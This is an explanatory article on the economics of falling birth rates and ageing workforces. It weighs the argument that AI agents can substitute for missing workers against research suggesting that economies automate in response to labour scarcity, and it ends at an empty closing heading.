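# AI agents as substitutes for population growth in ageing economies

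## How a shrinking and ageing population affects an economy

Birth rates have fallen in most of the world, and many countries have, or will soon have, fewer people of working age and more people in retirement. Governments usually respond by trying to raise births, admit immigrants or keep older people in work. Some technologists, investors and officials now argue that artificial intelligence (AI) agents can make up for the missing work. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or accounting software, to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. AI labour is the work that AI systems do, measured by the human work it could replace. The substitution argument is the claim that AI labour can offset the economic effects of a shrinking or ageing workforce. To judge that claim, we need to know roughly how large those effects are.

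### The fall in births

Births worldwide fell from 3.78 per 100 people in 1950 to 1.71 in 2025, according to *Why falling birth rates haven't slowed economic growth* (MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, 2026). The rate fell in both industrialised and developing countries. The United Nations (2024) expects world population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. That would be the first sustained decline since the plague of the 1300s. The UN's projection for 2100 is 700 million lower than its projection a decade earlier. One person in four lives in a country whose population has peaked.

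The usual measure of a country's fertility is the total fertility rate, the number of children an average woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. Without immigration, a population needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself. The Congressional Budget Office, the US Congress's non-partisan budget agency, estimates in *The Demographic Outlook* (2026) that the US rate is 1.58 this year. Japan's rate fell to a record low of 1.14 in 2025, according to Jiji Press's *Japan 2025 Births Hit Record Low of 671,000*. South Korea's was 0.80 even after births rose 6.7% in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026). If a rate of 0.80 lasted, each generation would be less than half the size of its parents' generation.

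A fall in births takes about two decades to reach the labour market, so the number of young people entering it is unusually easy to forecast. China recorded 14.7 million births in 2019 and 7.9 million in 2025, according to *China's birth rate fell to a record low last year* (2026) by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. China counts people as being of working age from 16, so the group reaching working age in 2041 will be about 46% smaller than the group reaching it in 2035. Later births cannot change the size of either group, and BOFIT describes the effect of migration on China's population as negligible.

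### Fewer people, fewer workers, older workers

A smaller population, a smaller workforce and an older workforce affect an economy differently, but they are often not distinguished in discussions of "population decline". If the population and the workforce shrink at the same pace, the economy may become smaller without the average person becoming poorer. If the workforce shrinks faster than the population, each worker has to support more people. If the workforce ages but stays the same size, the effect on output depends on how productivity changes with age.

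A country's working-age population can shrink even while its total population grows, as South Korea's 2025 census shows. The total grew by only about 10,000, while the population aged 15 to 64 fell by nearly 400,000 and the population aged 65 and over grew by more than 600,000 (이희경, 2026, *잠재성장률 좌우하는 생산연령인구 비중 70% 밑으로*). KOSIS, the country's official statistics portal, lists 362,968 deaths in 2025 against 254,341 births. The total still grew because an increase in foreign residents, now above 4% of the population, made up for the loss of Korean nationals (Lee, 2026, *Foreign population tops 4% as Korea grapples with aging workforce*).

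Japan's population is already falling, and faster than before. The 2025 census counted 122,972,528 people, 2.5% fewer than in 2020, compared with a 0.7% drop over the previous five years. Between 2020 and 2025, the number of Japanese citizens fell by 4.27 million while the number of foreign residents rose by 1.09 million, according to Nippon.com's *Japan Census Highlights Accelerating Population Decline* (2026).

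In Japan, however, total employment rose by 5% between 1995 and 2024, even though the population aged 15 to 64 shrank by about 15%, from 86.9 million to 73.7 million. Employment grew because more women and older people took jobs. ERE, the recruiting trade site that reports this comparison, expects persistent shortages once there are no more women and older people to bring into work. The same shift made the workforce older. About 9.43 million people aged 65 or over had jobs in 2025, roughly 13.8% of all workers, according to Xinhua's *Proportion of people aged 65 or older in Japan hits record high* (2026).

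China's population and its working-age population are both shrinking. The total fell by 3.39 million in 2025 to 1,404.89 million, with 7.92 million births and 11.31 million deaths, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The number of people aged 16 to 59 fell by almost twice as much, 6.6 million, while the number over 60 rose by 13 million, according to BOFIT. The UN projects a population of 633 million in 2100, AP reported in *World population is projected to grow*. Projections that far out depend on guesses about people whose parents are not yet born, so they deserve far less confidence than the figures for 2041.

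The United States is ageing, but its population is still growing. The Congressional Budget Office projects growth from 349 million people in 2026 to 364 million in 2056, when growth stops. It expects deaths to exceed births from 2030, after which all growth comes from immigration. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Demographic, Economic, and Conventional Budget Outlook, 2026-2056* (2026) projects that deaths will first exceed births in the mid-2030s and that the population will still be growing slightly, by 0.08% a year, in 2056. These projections depend heavily on immigration policy, which can change quickly. The budget office estimates net immigration at only 410,000 in 2025 but assumes an average of 1.2 million a year from 2037 to 2056. In February 2026 it cut its estimate of the working-age population in 2035 by 2.4 million. Bove (2026), in *Trump's immigration curbs*, attributes the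 cut partly to stricter immigration policy.

### The old-age dependency ratio

The standard measure of ageing is the old-age dependency ratio, the number of people aged 65 and over as a share of the working-age population. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defines working age as 20 to 64. Its members' combined working-age population is starting to fall. On UN projections, their dependency ratio will reach 52% in 2060, almost three times its 1980 level, and will pass 70% in some countries. A ratio of 52% means slightly fewer than two people of working age for each older person.

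South Korea has one of the steepest paths. Its statistics ministry expects the ratio to rise from 31.3 in 2026 to 50.1 in 2036 and 100.8 by 2066, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's elderly population reaches 21.6 pct amid rapid population aging* (2026). People over 65 would then outnumber those aged 15 to 64. Japan's ratio is already near 49, based on a rough calculation from the census share of people aged 65 and over, 29.4% in Japan Today's *Japan elderly population hits fresh high at 29.4%*, and the 73.47 million people aged 15 to 64 in *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics* (2026) from FRED, a US Federal Reserve database.

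American sources often invert the ratio. The Congressional Budget Office reports 2.7 people aged 25 to 64 for every person aged 65 or over in 2026 and projects 2.2 in 2056. In the usual form, the ratio rises from about 37 to about 45 people aged 65 or over per 100 people aged 25 to 64.

These figures are not strictly comparable, because the age ranges differ. In China's official data, dividing the population aged 65 and over by the population aged 16 to 59 gives a ratio of 26, but counting everyone aged 60 and over as old raises it to 38 in the same year. The ratio also measures age rather than employment, so a 70-year-old Japanese shop worker counts as a dependant and an unemployed 40-year-old counts as support. This makes it a poor guide to how many people are working, though it is still a reasonable guide to future pressure on pensions.

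### The arithmetic of growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. It equals the number of workers multiplied by output per worker, which economists also call labour productivity. For small yearly changes, the growth rates add up:

GDP growth ≈ workforce growth + growth in output per worker

GDP equals the number of workers multiplied by output per worker. This is true by definition, whatever causes either part to change. In China in 2025, for example, GDP grew 5.0% and output per worker grew 6.1%, so the number of workers must have fallen by about 1%. GDP per person grew 5.1%, a little faster than GDP, because the population also fell slightly.

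If a country's workforce shrinks by 1% a year and its population by 0.5%, output per worker must grow by about 1% a year to keep GDP from falling. To keep GDP per person from falling, it must grow by only about 0.5% a year, because fewer people share the output. These small annual changes compound over time. In the table, each quantity starts at 100.

| | Start | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 100 | 86 |
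| Workforce | 100 | 74 |
| Output per worker needed to hold GDP steady | 100 | 135 |
| Output per worker needed to hold GDP per person steady | 100 | 116 |

After 30 years the workforce is 26% smaller. If half the population worked at the start, about 43% works at the end. Each remaining worker must then produce 35% more to keep total GDP unchanged, but only 16% more to keep GDP per person unchanged. GDP per person is the closer measure of living standards, while total GDP matters more for obligations that do not shrink with the population, such as existing public debt.

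For GDP per person in the same country to grow by 1% a year rather than stay constant, output per worker would have to grow by about 1.5% a year. The OECD has made more realistic projections for its members. If productivity keeps growing at its current rate, it expects growth in GDP per person to slow from 1% a year in 2006–19 to an average of 0.6% a year in 2024–60. Over 36 years, growth of 1% a year would raise GDP per person by 43%, while growth of 0.6% would raise it by 24%. The OECD expects a slowdown in every member country except Ireland and the United States.

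The identity leaves open where growth in output per worker comes from. Part of it comes from capital: a worker with better machines, buildings and software produces more. Economists call the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain total factor productivity. It covers better technology and better organisation, along with anything the statisticians failed to measure. The usual way to split growth among these sources also uses the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, with the rest going to owners of capital. If *s* is the labour share, then:

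GDP growth ≈ total factor productivity growth + *s* × workforce growth + (1 − *s*) × capital growth

The formula assumes competitive markets, in which pay reflects what an extra worker adds to output. If the labour share is 60% and the workforce falls by 1% while nothing else changes, GDP falls by only 0.6%, because the remaining workers have more equipment each. They may not keep that extra equipment, because firms with fewer staff have less reason to replace every machine. If capital also shrinks by 1%, GDP falls by the full 1%. In the 30-year example, with capital growing or shrinking in line with GDP, total factor productivity would have to grow by about 0.6% a year to hold GDP steady and by about 0.3% a year to hold GDP per person steady.

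AI can affect several terms in this formula. Data centres and software are capital, and the improved ways of working that come with them raise total factor productivity. An AI agent that does a whole job resembles an extra worker, but the income it generates goes to whoever owns or sells the system. If AI agents took over a large part of production, the labour share could fall even while GDP rose.

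### Three ways decline may do harm

A shrinking and ageing population affects an economy most directly by reducing the number of workers. Firms that cannot hire enough people leave jobs unfilled or turn down orders. In April 2025, one in six industrial firms and one in four service firms in the euro area said in surveys that a lack of labour was limiting production. According to the OECD, those shares were below their post-pandemic peaks but above 2019 levels, even though the economy had weakened. A shortage of workers may also push firms to invest in labour-saving technology, and the MIT initiative reports that lower birth rates have not reduced total output since 1950.

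A smaller population also has fewer of the people who create new technology by doing research, starting companies or improving how a job is done. Many economists assume that older workers are less innovative and less likely to found companies. A shortage of innovators would lower growth in output per worker, the term in the identity that has to rise when the workforce shrinks. It could also do more lasting damage than an unfilled job, because later inventions build on earlier ones.

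The last effect is that there are fewer taxpayers per retiree. Many public pension systems pay today's retirees out of today's wages. In the simplest case, where everyone of working age has a job and everyone over 65 draws a pension worth half the average wage, the required tax on wages is half the dependency ratio. Under South Korea's projections, that tax would rise from about 16% of wages in 2026 to 25% in 2036 and 50% in 2066. Real systems also draw on reserves and other taxes, so these figures illustrate the mechanism rather than forecast any country's tax rate. In the United States, Social Security (the public pension) and Medicare (health insurance for older people) rely heavily on payroll taxes (Fortune China, 2026). If an AI agent takes over a retired employee's work, it earns no wage, so the government collects no payroll tax on that work.

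## The view that AI agents can stand in for missing workers

Supporters of the substitution argument expect AI to do much of the work that a smaller workforce would leave undone. The venture capitalist Andreessen (2026) gives one of the fullest versions in *Marc Andreessen*, an episode of Lenny's Podcast. By his account, US productivity over the past 50 years has grown at about half its pace between 1940 and 1970, and a third of its pace between 1870 and 1940, while birth rates have dropped below replacement in many countries, including the United States and China. He argues that an economy with fewer people and no new technology would shrink, and new jobs and industries would stop appearing. "If we didn't have AI, we'd be in a panic right now," he says. Instead, "we're going to have AI and robots precisely when we actually need them", and he expects the people who still work to be "at a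 premium".

Andreessen overstates the decline when he says that the planet will depopulate over the next 100 years. The UN projects two billion more people in 2100 than in 2024. But the argument does not depend on a worldwide collapse, because the working-age population is already shrinking in countries such as Japan and China.

### The argument step by step

With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

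1. In many countries the workforce will shrink for decades, and births, immigration and later retirement will not fully make up the loss.
2. When the workforce shrinks, total output falls unless output per worker grows at least as fast as the workforce shrinks.
3. Without AI, output per worker will grow too slowly to keep the economy growing and support more retirees.
4. AI systems can do much of the work that the missing people would have done.
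5. Firms and public services can put these systems to work in the countries and jobs that lack people, and can do so in time.
6. Therefore AI labour can offset the economic effects of a shrinking workforce.

Step 2 is arithmetic. Step 1 is well supported for East Asia but less so for the United States, where the size of the workforce depends heavily on immigration policy. Step 3 is weaker than Andreessen suggests, because he compares a future with AI to a future with no new technology. He describes a shrinking economy, but the OECD expects its members' GDP per person to keep rising even at today's rate of productivity growth, though more slowly than before.

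Most of the disagreement is about steps 4 and 5, and Andreessen himself gives a reason to doubt step 5. He expects AI to change the economy gradually because licensing rules, unions and professional cartels hold it back. He says ChatGPT is almost certainly a better doctor than most people's own, but it cannot get a medical licence. He makes this argument to calm fears of sudden job losses, but the same obstacles would delay AI's arrival in health care, where an ageing population most needs extra labour.

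Step 4 is also hard to reconcile with Andreessen's prediction about wages. The effect on wages depends partly on how readily AI can take the place of human labour, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If an AI agent can do a missing accountant's job cheaply, employers have little reason to pay the remaining accountants a premium. Human workers become more valuable where AI cannot do the job, or where it makes them more productive. Andreessen could be right about both the missing workers and the wages only if AI replaces people in some jobs and leaves them scarce in others.

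### Three claims of different strength

People who make the argument often move between three claims, which need very different amounts of evidence.

| Claim | What changes | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| AI raises output per worker | Each remaining worker produces more | Workers and firms learn to use AI well |
| AI fills vacancies | AI systems do jobs that employers cannot fill | AI can do those particular jobs with little human help |
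| AI labour grows like a population, only faster | Total labour rises while the number of people falls | AI can do most kinds of work, and the supply of chips and electricity keeps up |

At a Financial Times conference in November 2026, Alex Schultz, head of data at Meta, said that the world desperately needs more productivity to look after its older people, and that AI would change existing jobs and create new ones instead of wiping out much of the labour market, according to *Meta-chef* (Stenlund, 2026). Meta plans to raise another $95 billion for AI, so the company has a stake in people believing this. Schultz also acknowledged limits. AI agents now handle more than a tenth of certain tasks in Meta's data warehouse without human involvement, but fewer than half of Schultz's own team use AI tools effectively.

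The International Monetary Fund (IMF) also makes the productivity claim, with conditions. Its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said at the launch of an IMF book on Asia in Bangkok on 12 October 2026 that AI could raise growth in advanced Asian economies by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. If countries capture those gains, "they will more than offset the demographic pressure", according to AsiaOne's *Productivity gains from AI could help offset Asia's ageing population problem* (2026).

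In *Shaping Asia's Future*, a speech given seven months earlier, Georgieva (2026) had said that AI could raise annual growth by up to 0.8 percentage points. The size of the gain would depend on how much AI raises productivity and how it interacts with labour, and achieving it would require large investments in digital infrastructure and skills. Four days after the book launch, she warned that AI's risks may exceed its opportunities without adequate safeguards and an ethical framework, according to AsiaOne's *IMF chief says AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards* (2026).

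Whether AI would "more than offset" ageing depends on which loss we compare it with. In *Asia's New Growth Challenge*, Srinivasan (2026), head of the IMF's Asia and Pacific department, expects a shrinking population to take about 0.3 percentage points a year off Asia's growth by 2050, and AI and related technologies to add between 0.2 and 1 point. At the bottom of that range, AI would not quite offset the loss.

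AI would have to offset a larger loss of workers in the countries that are ageing fastest. Countries such as China, Japan and South Korea could lose nearly 25% of their working population by 2050, according to AsiaOne's report on the IMF book's findings. That is about 1.2% a year. If labour's share of income is 60% and capital is unaffected, the loss reduces annual growth by about 0.7 percentage points. If capital shrinks along with the workforce, the reduction is the full 1.2 points. An AI gain of 0.75 points, the middle of Georgieva's range, would roughly offset the smaller reduction but fall almost half a point short of the larger one.

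A further difficulty is that Thailand is losing workers now but may have to wait years for most of AI's productivity gains. The IMF calls this a "timing problem", according to The Nation Thailand's *IMF warns Thailand faces ageing risk as Asia hits turning point* (2026). Srinivasan said at the launch that emerging economies are less able than rich ones to benefit from AI, although reforms that raise skills and productivity could bring adoption forward by a decade or more. Andreessen's claim that AI is arriving exactly when it is needed is therefore more plausible for Japan than for Thailand.

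Larry Fink, chief executive of the asset manager BlackRock, comes closer to claiming that AI will take over the jobs themselves. At a World Economic Forum meeting in Riyadh in April 2024, he argued that among developed countries "the big winners are countries that have shrinking populations", according to The Sociable's *Social problems in substituting humans for machines will be easier* (2024). He reasoned that countries with few young people and closed borders will develop robots and AI quickly, and will have less social trouble when machines replace people.

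This view has some merit, because a machine that takes over a retiring worker's job puts nobody out of work. But if the machine does a different job, the workers it displaces must be able to fill the retiree's vacancy. If AI replaces junior programmers while care homes are short of staff, a country can have unemployment and unfilled jobs at the same time.

### Labour that can be copied

The strongest claim treats AI agents as a kind of population. A child takes about two decades to reach the labour market, but a company can start another copy of an AI agent as soon as it has the computing power to run it. Suppose that AI and human labour are perfect substitutes, so that we can simply add them:

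total labour = human labour + AI labour

In an invented example, human labour starts at 100 and shrinks by 1% a year, while AI labour starts at 2. In the first year AI labour must grow by 50%, from 2 to 3, to replace the lost unit of human labour. If it kept growing at that rate, after ten years it would reach about 115 while human labour fell to about 90, and total labour would have doubled. The ability to copy AI labour is so important to the argument because even a small amount of AI labour could more than make up for a shrinking workforce if it grew fast enough for long enough.

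The technology writer Kevin Kelly takes this idea furthest in *The Handoff to Bots*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. Kelly worries about shrinking markets as well as shrinking workforces, and proposes that artificial agents could both produce and consume. In this "synthetic economy", machines would use most of what other machines make, but people would remain the main beneficiaries and would be free for art, exploration and companionship. Kelly argues that existing workers would not lose out, because "we are replacing never-to-be-born humans with bots".

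Kelly's machine consumers are harder to defend than the machine workers. When a company's AI agents use electricity or buy data to produce a service, national accounts generally treat those purchases as costs of production or as investment. The purchases make people better off only if they eventually lead to something people want. In Kelly's own example, a person's agents watch a million times more video than the person does, so that the little the person watches is much better. The agents' viewing is a production input that benefits the person only by improving what they watch.

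Reznikova, Panchenko and Grod (2026), in *Digital Agents as Functional Equivalents of Economic Actors*, give an academic version of the copying claim. They describe an "algorithmic population" that is growing exponentially while human populations stagnate or decline. They also suggest that AI agents combined with robots could eventually build more machines like themselves. Their evidence for fast growth includes forecasts for the AI agent market, but these measure spending, which can rise much faster than the useful work agents do.

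They acknowledge two limits. The first is that agents need electricity. Copying software may cost almost nothing, but running a million copies does not. They therefore propose an "agent energy profile", the electricity required to run one unit of AI labour for a year. The second is that agents do not raise children or form political communities. They think agents can make up for a population's economic role but cannot replace the population as the basis of a society.

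### AI as a reason to admit fewer immigrants

Some advocates conclude that AI weakens the case for large-scale immigration. Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, said in a conversation with Fink at Davos in January 2026 that AI makes it "hard to imagine why we should have large-scale immigration". He made an exception for people with very specialised skills, according to Fox Business' *Palantir CEO suggests AI 'bolsters civil liberties'* (2026).

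Andreessen and Karp both connect AI with lower immigration, but for different reasons. Andreessen expects voters and governments to restrict immigration anyway, and sees AI as a way to make up for the lost workers. Karp treats AI as a reason for the restriction. Bloomberg's *Palantir CEO Says AI to Make Large-Scale Immigration Obsolete* (2026) summarised his argument that AI will displace so many jobs that countries will no longer need mass immigration. Karp expects AI to destroy "humanities jobs" while making technicians, such as workers who build batteries, more valuable. On this account, the technicians' jobs go to citizens who would otherwise have worked in offices, rather than to AI agents.

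Moving workers into understaffed jobs requires them to retrain, and often to move or accept different pay. *Palantir CEO says AI ‘will destroy’ humanities jobs* (Munis, 2026) reports that US unemployment among those aged 16 to 24 was 10.4% in December 2025, but an unemployed philosophy graduate cannot quickly become a nurse. Karp, Palantir's CEO, said that hospitals are short of doctors and nurses, and that AI can help them process incoming patients 10 to 15 times faster. Faster admissions would let existing staff treat more patients, which supports the claim that AI raises productivity, but the nursing vacancies would remain.

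Besides filling jobs, immigrants pay taxes, rent homes, buy goods and have children, and in 2025 they kept South Korea's total population from falling. To show that AI removes the case for large-scale immigration, Karp would need to show that AI can replace these contributions too, or that a country can do without them.

### Counting AI and people together

If AI agents are to count as additional workers, we need a unit that covers both agents and people. Reznikova and colleagues propose the cognitive full-time equivalent (cFTE), which is the cognitive work that one skilled worker in a particular profession does in a standard year of about 2,000 hours. An AI system that handles customer requests as quickly and as well as 50 human operators would count as 50 cFTE.

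The paper compares the cFTE to horsepower, a unit James Watt introduced so that buyers could compare steam engines with horses. The cFTE could be as practical for a manager working out how many people a customer-service system can stand in for. It could also help a government estimate how much work AI does in one profession.

Adding up cFTEs across a whole economy is harder. Horsepower measures one physical quantity, but cFTEs combine different kinds of work, such as legal research and customer service. The 50 operators and 30 developers add up to 80 cFTE, but they cannot staff a law firm. A trading system that does as much analysis as 200 analysts counts as 200 cFTE, even if its owner would never have hired more than ten. The unit also leaves out physical work, and a fair count would have to subtract the time people spend checking the output. These figures are illustrations, not estimates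 of how many cFTEs any country has.

Shin (2026), in *Beyond headcount and human capital*, takes a different approach. Shin's Effective Cognitive Population (ECP) adjusts a country's population for its people's health and skills, and for how well prepared the country is to use AI:

ECP = N × H × (1 + A × C)

*N* is the number of people. *H* is the expected lifetime productivity of a child born in the country today, compared with a benchmark of full health and education. Shin calculates it from *S*, the country's score on a World Bank human capital index, as *H* = exp((*S* − 325)/100), where 325 is the benchmark score. *A* measures digital infrastructure, innovation and economic integration, and *C* measures regulation and ethics. Both come from the IMF's AI Preparedness Index and run from 0 to 1. A country with 50 million people, an *H* of 0.5, an *A* of 0.7 and a *C* of 0.8 would have an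 ECP of 39 million, compared with 25 million without the AI term.

Shin calculated the ECP for 144 countries and checked how closely it tracked their total output in 2024. Population alone accounted for 62% of the variation in output between countries. Adjusting for human capital raised that to 85%, and adding the AI term raised it to 88%, so most of the improvement came from health, education and employment. When Shin ranked the countries by ECP instead of population, 89 moved at least ten places, but 76 of them had already moved that far after the human-capital adjustment alone.

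Even the last three percentage points are weak evidence about AI labour. The preparedness scores date from 2023, before AI agents did much commercial work, and richer countries tend to score higher on them. Shin also found no statistical support for the idea that *A* and *C* reinforce each other, but keeps their product in the formula as a rule for planners. Shin chose a scale on which the AI term can at most double a country's figure, so the extra 14 million people in the example are not an estimate of what AI adds. Shin states that the work does not forecast population decline or estimate AI's causal effect on productivity.

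The ECP can help a government see whether skills, infrastructure or regulation is holding the country back, but it does not count AI agents, so it cannot test the claim that AI labour grows like a population. If a country's population fell by 10% and its scores stayed the same, its ECP would also fall by 10%, however many agents its companies ran.

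## The view that economies adapt to scarce workers on their own

Some economists argue that when young workers become scarce, firms have a stronger reason to develop and buy machines that do the work instead, so a fall in births leads to automation that makes up for part of the lost labour. They therefore doubt the substitution argument's assumption that, without AI, output per worker would grow too slowly to make up for a shrinking workforce. On this view, AI continues an old process, and ageing countries were not heading for a crisis that only AI could prevent.

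John Hicks proposed in 1932 that when an input is scarce, inventors look for ways to use less of it. In 1962 H. J. Habakkuk used the idea to explain why the United States took up labour-saving machinery faster than Britain in the nineteenth century. Robert Allen argued in 2009 that Britain industrialised first because its labour was scarce and expensive. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history and tests the idea on the fall in births since 1950.

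Their test builds on earlier work by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In 2017 the two reported that countries that aged faster between 1990 and 2015 had not grown more slowly. In 2022 they reported that ageing countries, and ageing parts of the United States, had adopted robots and other automation faster, which could explain the earlier result. The effect was strongest in industries that employ many young and middle-aged workers.

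### How scarcity could bring automation

The mechanism has four steps:

1. Births fall, and about 20 years later fewer young people start work.
2. Employers compete for the young workers who remain, and wages rise.
3. A machine that does a young worker's job now saves more money, so firms buy more of these machines and inventors have more reason to develop them.
4. Machines take over some of the work, and output per worker rises.

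Output per worker can rise while total output falls. Acemoglu and colleagues use a simple model to show when total output would hold up. If the number of young workers changes by a small percentage, then:

change in GDP (%) ≈ *s* × (1 − *R*) × change in young workers (%)

Here *s* is the share of national income that goes to these workers, and *R* is the ratio of two elasticities. The numerator measures how strongly automation lowers the value of an extra young worker, and the denominator measures how quickly the benefit of further automation declines as firms automate more. Suppose *s* is 60% and the workforce shrinks by 10%. If technology does not respond, *R* is 0 and GDP falls by 6%. If *R* is 0.5, GDP falls by 3%. If *R* is 1, GDP stays the same, and if *R* is 1.5, it rises by 3%.

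In the model, an economy can produce more with fewer workers because its firms automate too little to begin with. A company that develops a new technology captures only part of the benefit, so it develops less than would be best for the economy as a whole. A shortage of workers leads it to automate more.

A shortage of workers encourages invention only when the technology replaces workers, as an AI agent would if it did a missing accountant's job. If a technology makes workers more productive instead, a smaller workforce has less use for it, and the shortage discourages its invention. The more modest claims about AI involve this second kind of technology, such as a tool that makes each nurse more effective, which is worth less to a country with fewer nurses.

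### Seven decades of birth rates

Acemoglu and colleagues compare countries and also 722 US commuting zones, areas where most residents both live and work. They measure the birth rate as births per 100 people. For countries, the main comparison relates the birth rate in 1950 to growth in GDP per adult aged 20 to 70 between 1970 and 2020. They call this measure "GDP per worker", although it includes adults without jobs. For commuting zones, they relate the birth rate in 1940 to wage growth between 1960 and 2020, holding constant the mix of ages, sexes, races and education levels. Both comparisons adjust for starting income and the starting numbers of younger and older adults.

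They use old birth rates because a place's current age structure partly reflects its economy. A booming city attracts young migrants, which makes its population younger. Migrants in 1990 could not change how many babies a city had in 1940. The method still assumes that whatever led people to have fewer children then did not also make their region grow faster decades later.

A country with a birth rate one percentage point lower had GDP per working-age adult 25% higher 40 years later and 34% higher 60 years later. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative gives these figures as 22% and 29%, which are the differences in log points. Log points are close to percentages only when they are small. The difference in GDP appears only after the smaller generation reaches working age, as we would expect if the smaller generation caused it.

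One percentage point is about half the fall in the world's birth rate since 1950. In 1950 the US birth rate was 1.6 points lower than Mexico's, and on this estimate that difference explains 74% of the gap in annual growth between the two countries from 1970 to 2020. Little of the gap would then be due to other factors such as schools, government or trade.

The table gives the main results for a birth rate one point lower, in log points, with 95% margins of error calculated from the published standard errors.

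| | Countries | US commuting zones |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | GDP per working-age adult, 1970–2020 | Average weekly wage, 1960–2020 |
| Basic estimate | +23 (± 22) | +15 (± 8) |
| Estimate with all controls | +4 (± 24) | +7 (± 4) |
| Fall in the workforce 50 years after the births | 16 | 7 |
| Effect on total GDP or total earnings | None detected | None detected |

The result for countries nearly disappears once the comparison also allows for education, urbanisation and world region. Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, calls this a red flag because, if measured differences explain most of an effect, unmeasured ones may explain the rest. Acemoglu and colleagues write that the comparison can no longer identify the effect of birth rates once it includes all the controls together. The margin of error partly supports them. It includes both zero and the original 23, so the fully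 controlled comparison neither supports nor refutes the result.

The wage result holds up better, but Smith doubts the explanation because American cities are not independent of one another. Talented people may have moved from Gary, Indiana, to Boston after 1970, and biotech and software firms may have followed them. Boston's wages would then have pulled ahead whatever its birth rate had been in 1940. One of the study's own checks gives some support to this objection. In a version that uses two 30-year periods, the basic estimate is 11 log points. It falls to 7 after controlling for each area's starting mix of industries, and to 3, about a quarter of the basic estimate, after adding the other controls.

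The finding on total GDP matters most for the substitution argument, because it implies that technology fully made up for the loss of workers. The central estimate is almost exactly zero, but the margin of error ranges from about 22% lower GDP to about 30% higher. Smith objects that failing to find a loss is different from showing that there was none. A version that splits the half-century into two 25-year periods is more precise and puts total GDP about 13 log points higher, give or take 12. A large loss therefore looks unlikely in the countries and years studied, though a small one remains possible.

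Smith also objects to measuring GDP per working-age adult, because living standards depend on GDP per person, including children and people over 70. This objection is much weaker if total GDP did not fall, because fewer people then shared the same output.

### Did technology make up the difference?

Fifty years after a one-point fall in the birth rate, the working-age population was about 16 log points smaller. With a labour share of 60%, that alone would lower GDP by about 9.6 log points. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that total factor productivity was 15 log points higher by then, more than offsetting the loss. However, total factor productivity is a residual, so the estimate would also include any faster growth in countries with low birth rates that had an unrelated cause, such as better government.

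Patents give more direct evidence of what people were inventing. The study covers three groups of patents: those from labour-intensive industries, those in information and communication technology, and those whose text closely matches descriptions of workers' tasks, which it counts as automation. In countries with lower birth rates, all three groups made up a growing share of new patents. Over the 20 years from 1990, only the result for information and communication technology is statistically significant. A birth rate one point lower in 1970 went with an extra rise of about 10 percentage points in that group's share over the period. The automation result, which is closest to the theory, is weaker and statistically significant only in the first decade.

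Patents also record where a company invents a technology, but the theory is mostly about where firms use it. Changes in exports and employment are therefore useful evidence. Countries with lower birth rates moved towards high-tech exports, and employment in commuting zones with lower birth rates moved towards industries that spend heavily on research.

Acemoglu and colleagues also check three other explanations: that smaller families let more women work, that parents and schools invested more in each child, and that people left farming for factories. They find little support for any of them. In the commuting zones, for example, lower birth rates went with more college degrees, but the extra degrees would account for only about 1.5 log points of a total wage increase of more than 10.

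Summaries of the study differ in how firmly they state the cause. The MIT initiative writes that labour scarcity "causes firms to invest in technology". The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which published the paper, qualifies this explanation with "perhaps" in its summary, *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026). NBER's wording is closer to the paper's conclusion, which describes the evidence for the technology explanation as indirect.

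### Fewer people or fewer young people?

A fall in births makes a population both smaller and older, so birth rates alone cannot show which change leads to automation. Acemoglu and colleagues use deaths in the Second World War to separate the two. Civilian deaths reduced the population at all ages, while military deaths were mostly among young men, so they also made the workforce older.

Across 31 countries, military deaths equal to 1% of the 1935 population were associated with GDP per person 9.1 log points higher in 1985. Civilian deaths on the same scale were associated with GDP per person 3.6 log points lower, although that estimate is within the margin of error. This difference fits the theory that the gains come from a shortage of young workers rather than from a small population. In a separate study of France by Bergeaud and colleagues, regions that lost more soldiers in the First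 World War later produced more labour-saving patents, which also fits the theory.

It is hard to accept the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's claim that the war was a natural experiment, affecting countries differently for reasons unrelated to their economies. Industrial powers could field larger armies, and so lose more soldiers, and they also had the engineers and institutions to rebuild quickly. The comparison allows for income in 1935 but not for these differences, and with only 31 countries it is suggestive at most.

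If the result is right, it is a warning for countries where births stay low. When a birth rate falls, the young become scarcer relative to the old for several decades, and this shift encourages automation. If the birth rate then stays at the lower level, the shift eventually stops, but the population decline, which went with lower income after the war, continues.

### A US study that finds the opposite

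Maestas, Mullen and Powell (2022) find in *The Effect of Population Aging on Economic Growth* that ageing slowed growth in US states between 1980 and 2010. When the share of adults aged 60 and over rose by 10%, for example from 24% to 26.4%, GDP per adult was 5.5% lower than it would otherwise have been. They estimate that ageing reduced US growth by 0.3 percentage points a year over the period.

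They too had to deal with migration, since young people leave declining states, so they predicted each state's ageing from its earlier population. For example, they could take Alabama's 40-year-olds in 1980 and assume that over the next 20 years this group changed in size by the same proportion as the whole country's 40-year-olds did. This predicts how many 60-year-olds Alabama would have in 2000, and leaves out anyone who moved to or from the state because of its economy. Predictions based on populations 10, 20, 30 and 40 years earlier gave similar answers.

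Two-thirds of the loss came from lower output per hour, whereas the adaptation view predicts that it would rise. The other third came from people leaving work. Hourly wages fell by 3.4% for workers aged 60 and over and by 2.9% for those aged 40 to 59. Maestas and colleagues suggest that younger workers may become less productive when experienced colleagues retire, or that older populations start fewer businesses. They found slightly more capital per worker in ageing states, but the increase was too small to make up the loss and was not statistically significant. Their result already includes the effect of any automation that ageing brought to a state within the decade.

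### Can both results be right?

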